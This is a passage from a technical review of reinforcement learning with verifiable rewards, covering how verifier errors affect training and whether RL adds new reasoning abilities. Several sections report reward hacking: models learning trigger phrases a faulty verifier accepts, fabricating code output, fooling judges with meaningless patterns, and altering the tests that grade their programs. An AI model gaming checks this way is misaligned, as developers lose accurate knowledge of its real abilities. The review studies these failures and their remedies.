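RLVR rewards whatever the verifier accepts, and verifiers make mistakes. A program that compares answers may reject 1/2 because the answer key lists 0.5, which is a false negative. A set of tests may miss the one input on which a program fails, so that the faulty program earns the reward, which is a false positive. The damage depends less on how common these errors are than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

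### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.05, a gap of 0.80. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. If $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the gap is

$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Youden's index, $J$, is a verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the average reward as $J r^*+\rho^+$, where $r^*$ is the reward a perfect verifier would give and $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate adds the same amount to every answer's average reward, so subtracting the group average removes it and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J$.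 If $J$ is 0.8 and the model solves a problem half the time, a correct answer gets a weight of +0.40 on average instead of +0.50, and a wrong one gets −0.40 instead of −0.50. The average update has the same direction but is a fifth smaller.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes hard problems more sensitive to verifier errors. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the same verifier rewards 5.8% of its answers, and only about one in seven of those is correct. After the division, the gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers is about 3.4, roughly a third of the 10 that a perfect verifier would give.

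In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a whole training run and predicted that a model improves if $J$ is positive, stays the same if $J$ is zero, and gets worse if $J$ is negative. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
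|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The analysis also predicts that random errors change only the speed of learning, and that every run with a positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. The prediction also assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, the same analysis predicts that the model settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so more training wouldn't close the gap.

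False positives did more harm than false negatives in the two runs with a $J$ of 0.3. Rad and colleagues say this fits their theory, but their formula for late training favors the verifier without false negatives, which did worse. A simpler explanation is that the model failed most problems at the start. At a pass rate of 12.8%, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives only about 17% of its rewards to correct ones, while a verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers gives few rewards, but only to correct answers.

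Some models still improve when many of their rewards are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though $J$ was still 0.4. So $J$ alone doesn't determine the outcome, and results from one model family may not apply to another. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random.

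### Which way verifiers err

When programs that compare a final answer with a key make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used ones on answers from a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder problem sets. They don't recognize that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes", or that 0.5π equals 90°. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers.

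The review by Gupta and Joshi includes an audit of 226,000 answers that the verifier rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. This is the share of rejections that were wrong, though other papers sometimes quote it as a false-negative rate. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejected, which could be much lower or higher.

Program tests mostly err the other way, accepting wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although about half of those programs turned out to be correct. In at least a quarter of the tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training, an automated search found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. But when language models wrote the tests for repairs, 62%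 of the tests were defective and rejected the correct fix.

Language-model judges tend to accept too much. On the 500 competition problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. The judge's $J$ is therefore 0.50 and the program's is 0.90. Some judges approve responses with no content, and larger judges aren't reliably better at rejecting them. Exceptions include a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a verifier checks and who built it, rather than on whether it is a program or a model.

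Most of these rates come from a fixed set of answers, but the answers a verifier checks during training keep changing. In one test, the share of wrong answers caught by a judge without an answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

### Errors that a model can exploit

Many verifiers make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature. It can't learn to cause random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Olmo 3 7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could track the models' true accuracy while using a deliberately faulty verifier to reward them.

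| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | Olmo 3 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
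| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The first broken verifiers only slowed training, though Olmo still ended well below its best when the verifier failed to reward half of its correct answers. When the models lost reward for using a format, they stopped using it. Qwen even got around a verifier that rejected every answer in English by learning to do its calculations in Chinese.

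Training that rewarded near misses plateaued. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the updates carried almost no signal. Rewarding the polite word had a similar effect, because the models just put it at the start of a normal solution. When the programming word was rewarded, they learned to write code they couldn't run and make up its output. This replaced the arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

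To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, the researchers used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Olmo already wrote each phrase in 5% to 15% of its answers. For each phrase $t$ they measured the conditional advantage,

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the phrase and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answer $y$. It is positive if answers with the phrase are correct more often than the others. A phrase in 12.1% of answers, with a conditional advantage of +0.27, led to a plateau at about 68% accuracy. One in 12.8% of answers, with −0.13, led to a collapse to 2%. A third had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. It did no harm, and accuracy reached 89%.

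The phrase that ruined training can have appeared in at most about 15% of wrong answers at the start, so $J$ was then roughly 0.85. The verifier that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a $J$ of only 0.50, yet Olmo reached 87% with it. The difference is that the model could exploit the phrase. An answer containing it always earned the reward, while an ordinary answer from the untrained model earned it about 16% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore made the phrase more common, which raised the false-positive rate. When the programming word earned the reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier.

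This makes a verifier hard to judge in advance. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially Olmo. The main patterns held over three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the experiments used a toy task with one planted flaw at a time, while real verifiers may have several.

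Verifiers can fail in the same way without being deliberately broken. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to recognize correct mathematical answers. On a fixed set of difficult cases, the share of correct answers it found rose from 49% to 62%, and a smaller share of its approvals were wrong. When they used it in reinforcement learning, its rewards began to rise away from the true accuracy at around step 450. The model it trained averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, while the model trained with a less accurate, general-purpose judge averaged 57.3%. These figures use the best saved version from each run, so they understate the harm. In another experiment in the review, with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten training runs collapsed, and most of the wrongly rewarded answers were empty.

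The danger is greater when a model can alter the verifier, for example by changing the tests that grade its program. In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first trained on examples written by another model, and only 1.2% of those examples contained such cheating. Two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

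### What a reward for the final answer leaves out

Even a perfect answer key doesn't check the reasoning, so a model could decide on its answer first and write the reasoning as decoration.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, scored written reasoning in two ways. To find out whether a model used its reasoning, they cut each chain of thought short at every token and made the model answer immediately. Their score for causal importance is

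$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, $p_T$ is the probability after all of them, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probabilities that is zero when they are equal. If the probability is 0.90 near the start and 0.95 at the end, the distance is about 0.005. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.95, the distance is 0.43.

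The second score, sufficiency, measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers deleted the answer from the chain and asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The chain counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same result. The two attempts can agree even when the chain skips steps, so an incomplete chain can pass. The test may also reject a short chain that doesn't repeat the question's details, even if a reader who has the question could follow it.

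After Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, its accuracy improved, but the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to reason. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

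The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended low, it did about as well as the version that reasoned, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned scored 18 points higher. So RLVR taught useful reasoning where the task needed it, and elsewhere it improved the answers even though the written reasoning contributed little. The models were small and could often solve these puzzles directly, so the share of reasoning that contributes little may be quite different in large models working on hard problems.

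Weak reasoning also seems to make a model more vulnerable to a bad answer key. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key wrong, while Llama models got worse at 50%. On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward hardly changed as more of the key was wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the answers. According to a language-model judge, the reasoning behind the Llama model's correct answers often didn't support them.

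### Remedies and the errors they address

The simplest remedy for false negatives is to check rejected answers a second time. Huang and colleagues kept the strict program and sent only the answers it rejected to a small language model. This raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% and took about a quarter more training time. Replacing the program entirely with a language model judge can lower scores. When Cai and colleagues let a 1.5-billion-parameter judge give all the rewards, four models scored between 1.2 and 11.5 points lower than with the program.

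Known error rates can also be used to correct the update. The correction has to come after GRPO normalizes the rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any earlier rescaling. In the version that worked best, an accepted answer gets a weight equal to the false-negative rate, and a rejected one gets that rate minus 1. With the earlier rates of 5% false positives and 15% false negatives, the weights are +0.15 and −0.85. A correct answer then averages 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0, and a wrong one averages −0.80, so the model learns by making wrong answers less likely.

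The correction needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate by rechecking a sample of the rejected answers. It improved on the uncorrected program by 1.4 to 2.4 points across the four models. In a harder test, where the false-negative rate depended on the answer's format, a model averaged 31.9% with the correction and 17.6% without it, compared with 20.3% before training. Zhu and Kang found that the correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers, even when it used the true error rates. No study in the review tested the correction against an error that a model can exploit.

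Remedies for exploitable errors are more specialized. Egashira and colleagues switched between the broken verifier and a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the broken verifier had rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The method also needs a trusted verifier, which many tasks don't have.

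Judges that give a direct verdict were harder to fool than judges that reason in writing first. Simple meaningless patterns fooled the reasoning judges in up to 78% of cases, while a training run with a direct judge showed no sign of exploitation. Another approach is to fine-tune a judge on the tricks that work against it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses, though a new search still found tricks that worked on 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

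Developers can repair faulty program tests. Fixing the 18 worst sets of tests in one collection removed about half of the false positives. Tightening the graders for tool-using agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate, though this was measured in evaluation, not training.

Improving poor reasoning requires a different signal. On eight puzzle tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues gave the model a little SFT on a stronger model's reasoning before RLVR. With 64 examples, causal importance after RLVR rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either score to the reward also raised both scores and kept accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gain remained after the researchers removed such copying.

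Rahman and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked reasoning also helped a Llama model learn from an unreliable answer key, provided the model had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. SFT on only the final solutions to the same problems helped much less.

Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defense against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. None trained a model on long tasks with tools.

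## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Even with a reliable checker, a higher score can come from solving new problems or from more consistently solving problems the base model already solved occasionally. Either could explain why R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose about fivefold during training. Researchers try to distinguish the two by giving the base model more attempts at each problem.

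### How a better model can lose with more attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. Over $N$ problems,

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 10% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and the second in 0.1%.

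| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 51% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 53% |

The trained model is 4.5 times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model scores higher when each gets seven attempts. Pass@1 depends on reliability, which training greatly improved on the first problem. With more attempts, reliability matters less, and the score comes closer to counting the problems a model can solve at all. The base model overtakes the trained model because the trained model has nearly lost the ability to solve the second problem.

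Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This is the share of sets of $k$ answers from the $n$ drawn that contain at least one correct answer. With one correct answer among four, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

### Base models that catch up

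In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew these curves for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other groups had trained, mostly with GRPO. For programming and questions about images, they started from models that had already gone through SFT. They sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers to most problems.

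The trained models led on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The DAPO model and another strongly trained one started nearly 30 points ahead on the 2024 AIME and also lost their lead with more attempts. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, 450 steps of GRPO raised the share of new competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%.

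They conclude that RLVR, as developers have practiced it so far, makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't teach it new ones. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, applied to reasoning. Reinforcement learning has taught programs to play Go from scratch, with no obvious limit to their skill, but a language model has vastly more possible moves. Its exploration stays close to the text that pretraining made likely, because text far from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

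The trained and base models also solved mostly the same problems. One trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems, and its base model solved all of those and four more. The trained model's answers have low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could plausibly have written them. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the limit doesn't come from the model's size.

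The perplexity evidence is the weakest part because it comes from only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the base model, that token makes the whole answer 10,000 times less likely but raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

The loss of coverage is also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, all six versions had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on 500 competition problems (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The GRPO version fell below the base model only after longer training, when it reached 95.4%, or four fewer problems solved.

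Other studies have found the same trade-off, or part of it. *What Broke & Why* reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three points. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model from before this training solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The study also found a modest real gain in reasoning after longer training.

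"Sharpening", the usual name for this effect, can be misleading if it means exaggerating the base model's existing preferences. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GRPO had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. A sampling method that favors answers the base model already rates as likely brought no gain on these problems. The researchers then let the base model write the answers but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain.

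Much of the improvement came from later choices, although the first word mattered a surprising amount. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and inserting the base model's top choice wherever the two models later disagreed gave only 14.7%. So training had changed a small number of decisions, often to something the base model didn't prefer.

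The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. It isn't a practical replacement because it has to run both models at every step, but the result suggests that a model can keep most of the accuracy gain while avoiding some of the coverage loss.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes, and luck matters more as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would hit the right answer at least once on about 64% of problems.

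Models can reach right answers through faulty reasoning, even though they don't guess at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 AIME, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, put its center in the wrong place, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

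Wen and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research Asia, therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution three times. When they compared the DAPO model with its base model using ordinary pass@k, they found the same crossing as Yue and colleagues. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva.

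They also explain why a reward that ignores the reasoning might improve it. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of answers with correct reasoning. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

$$(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)\ \text{for correct reasoning,}\qquad -p_c(\alpha-\beta)\ \text{for flawed reasoning}$$

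If $p_c$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, correct reasoning averages +0.64 and flawed reasoning −0.16. Training favors sound reasoning as long as it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may fail when a mistaken habit happens to produce right answers. The result also doesn't show whether the model needs its written reasoning, and in puzzle experiments Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues often found that it didn't.

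The judge may also favor the trained model. Its instructions list missing steps as an error, so a terse but sound solution can fail. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the base model was not only guessing. The curves for programming also crossed, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Flawed reasoning probably inflates base models' scores on the AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

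### Longer and broader training

Another reply is that the models in these comparisons had trained too briefly and on too few kinds of task. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within a single subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. They reported that longer reinforcement learning widened coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, summarize the *ProRL* results as large gains mainly where the base model rarely succeeded at first. Wen and colleagues say that Liu's group found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

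Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron (2025), which found statistically significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts. These gains were especially persistent on recent programming problems, where a base model can't easily guess the answers.

More training steps don't widen coverage by themselves. When Yue and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, pass@256 fell as training went on. But they used only 2,000 mathematics problems, so their run doesn't test the claim that training widens coverage when it is both broad and long.

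Agents may benefit more from reinforcement learning. *KARL* (2026) describes training GLM 4.5 Air, an openly available model, on tasks that require gathering knowledge over many steps. After three rounds of training, the model's score on one attempt matched the base model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the base model's best of sixteen. The researchers take this as evidence of new ability, but sixteen attempts aren't enough to show that, because base models in the mathematics experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained ones.

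### Building new skills from old ones

A solution to a hard problem usually combines several easier skills. A model might have all of these skills and still never combine them. If reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them, the result is arguably a new ability.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with invented functions that transform strings of text, so that the model couldn't have memorized the answers. The model first learned to predict the output of each function separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another then taught it to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual steps. Next-token training on the same data achieved none of this. In a blog post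 on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on the separate functions alone made the model excellent at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, found that practice on single steps could be enough. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, one of them modeled on a Rubik's cube, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of solving a problem with $M$ steps is

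$$P(q)\approx\prod_{j=1}^{M}P(s_j)$$

where $P(s_j)$ is the chance of getting step $j$ right. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time, about 70 times as often. In the experiments, accuracy on whole problems followed the product of the step accuracies fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

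Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. They treat a model as unable to solve a problem if it fails 128 times in a row, and as able to if it succeeds at least one time in eight. Their five-step example moves from the first category to the second. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues would call the same improvement sharpening.

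The findings on single-step practice probably disagree because some models already knew how to chain steps and others didn't. Working through an algebraic expression one operation at a time is a familiar procedure, so errors in the individual steps may have been the main obstacle for Wang's models. Yuan's models seem to have needed to learn how to chain steps.

Even practice on combined problems can fail. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on arithmetic problems of three to five parts. The models improved a lot if their earlier SFT had included two-part problems, but otherwise they didn't improve at all, even though they could do the separate parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately, often with over 69% accuracy on each, usually failed when a problem needed both.

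Results on other tasks are more encouraging. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and with unfamiliar calculation structures, though they stayed weak on some deeply nested ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

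*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results based on what the base model can do before training. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution common. If it can do every step but almost never completes the chain, it has to learn to combine the steps, which ordinary rewards may not teach. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs more pretraining data, SFT or distillation first.

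In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions could reliably do every step but failed to improve with reinforcement learning because they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combined problems was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

### When coverage grows and when it shrinks

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, saw both outcomes in one set of experiments in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been post-trained, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps of GRPO. They trained a second Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The next table shows how training on mathematics alone changed scores on other kinds of tasks.

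| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Calling tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on the same data raised Qwen's planning scores and lowered Gemma's, while tool-call scores fell for Qwen and rose for Gemma. Lower scores don't always mean that the model lost the underlying skill. In one example, the trained Qwen model was asked for facts about axolotls and made the right tool call, but the grader marked it wrong because the model then invented further exchanges and repeated the call.

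For comparison, Cheng and colleagues used SFT to train both models on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. SFT raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% from reinforcement learning. But it lowered Gemma's score on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten of them. Some of those scores fell to zero, which may reflect answers in an unusable format more than lost knowledge.

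The researchers then drew 1,024 answers to each problem in six benchmarks.

| Test | Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1,024 before | Pass@1,024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | Qwen | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| CodeContests | Qwen | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
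| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

The AIME results are too fragile to support either side. Each exam has 30 problems, and Qwen lost two on the 2024 exam and gained two on the 2025 exam. In three of those four cases, the model that solved the problem succeeded only one to three times in 1,024 attempts. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.29%, so another batch of samples could easily have reversed such a result. One of the six benchmarks, the multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond, is a poor measure of coverage because each question has four options, so random guessing would answer 99% of the questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

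BoxNet, a planning task in which the model has to move colored boxes to their targets, gives much stronger evidence that training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Qwen went from solving 34 of 100 problems to 51, and to 67 after training on mathematics and programming together. On one problem, the base Gemma model failed in all 1,024 attempts and the trained one succeeded in 749. Moving boxes has little to do with school mathematics, so part of what the models learned seems to have been general.

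Training on programming data also made the model lose the ability to solve some problems. One CodeContests problem asks for a sum over up to 100,000 inputs. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, for example by sorting the inputs first. The version trained on mathematics and programming never solved it, because all its programs ran too slowly. Across the 377 CodeContests problems, this version solved 12 that the base model never solved, but never solved 22 that the base model did. Its pass@1 still rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, so most of that improvement came from greater reliability on problems that both models could solve.

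Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort answers to 240 questions by method, or "route", to see what training had changed. For each question, they took 16 answers from the base Qwen model and 16 from the one trained on mathematics. The average number of different routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 with training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that didn't appear among the 16 base answers to the same question. On one problem about finding patterns in text, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

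That 12.7% is weak evidence of new methods, because a route the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. A fairer test would compare a second batch of base answers with the first, since some answers in the second batch would also follow routes missing from the first.

Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes with a model of reasoning in two stages. The language model first picks a strategy $z$ for a problem, then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and the change spreads to a new problem $x'$ to the extent that the network represents it like the training problems. In the limiting case, only the set $S(x')$ of most favored strategies survives, and they keep their original proportions:

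$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z\mid x')=\frac{\pi_0(z\mid x')}{\sum_{z'\in S(x')}\pi_0(z'\mid x')}\quad\text{for } z\in S(x')$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model. Every strategy outside $S(x')$ drops to zero.

Suppose the base model tries strategy A 95% of the time, B 4.99% and C 0.01%, and only C solves the problem. Its pass@1,024 is then about 10%. If training favors B and C, the probability of C rises to 0.2% and pass@1,024 rises to 87%. If training favors A and B, C disappears and the model never solves the problem. In this example, training can sharply raise coverage or reduce it to zero without creating a new strategy.

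The theory therefore shows that wider coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned a new strategy. It can't show that reinforcement learning never adds one, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies. It also assumes simplified features that real networks may not have. Cheng and colleagues don't measure which strategies the training favors for a particular new problem, so the theory can explain a gain or loss afterwards but can't yet predict one.

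### Is one success in 1,024 attempts an ability?

Under the pass@k argument, a base model can already solve a problem if even one of 1,024 samples is correct. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) formalizes this idea by defining a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Training expands the boundary only if it adds a problem to that set.

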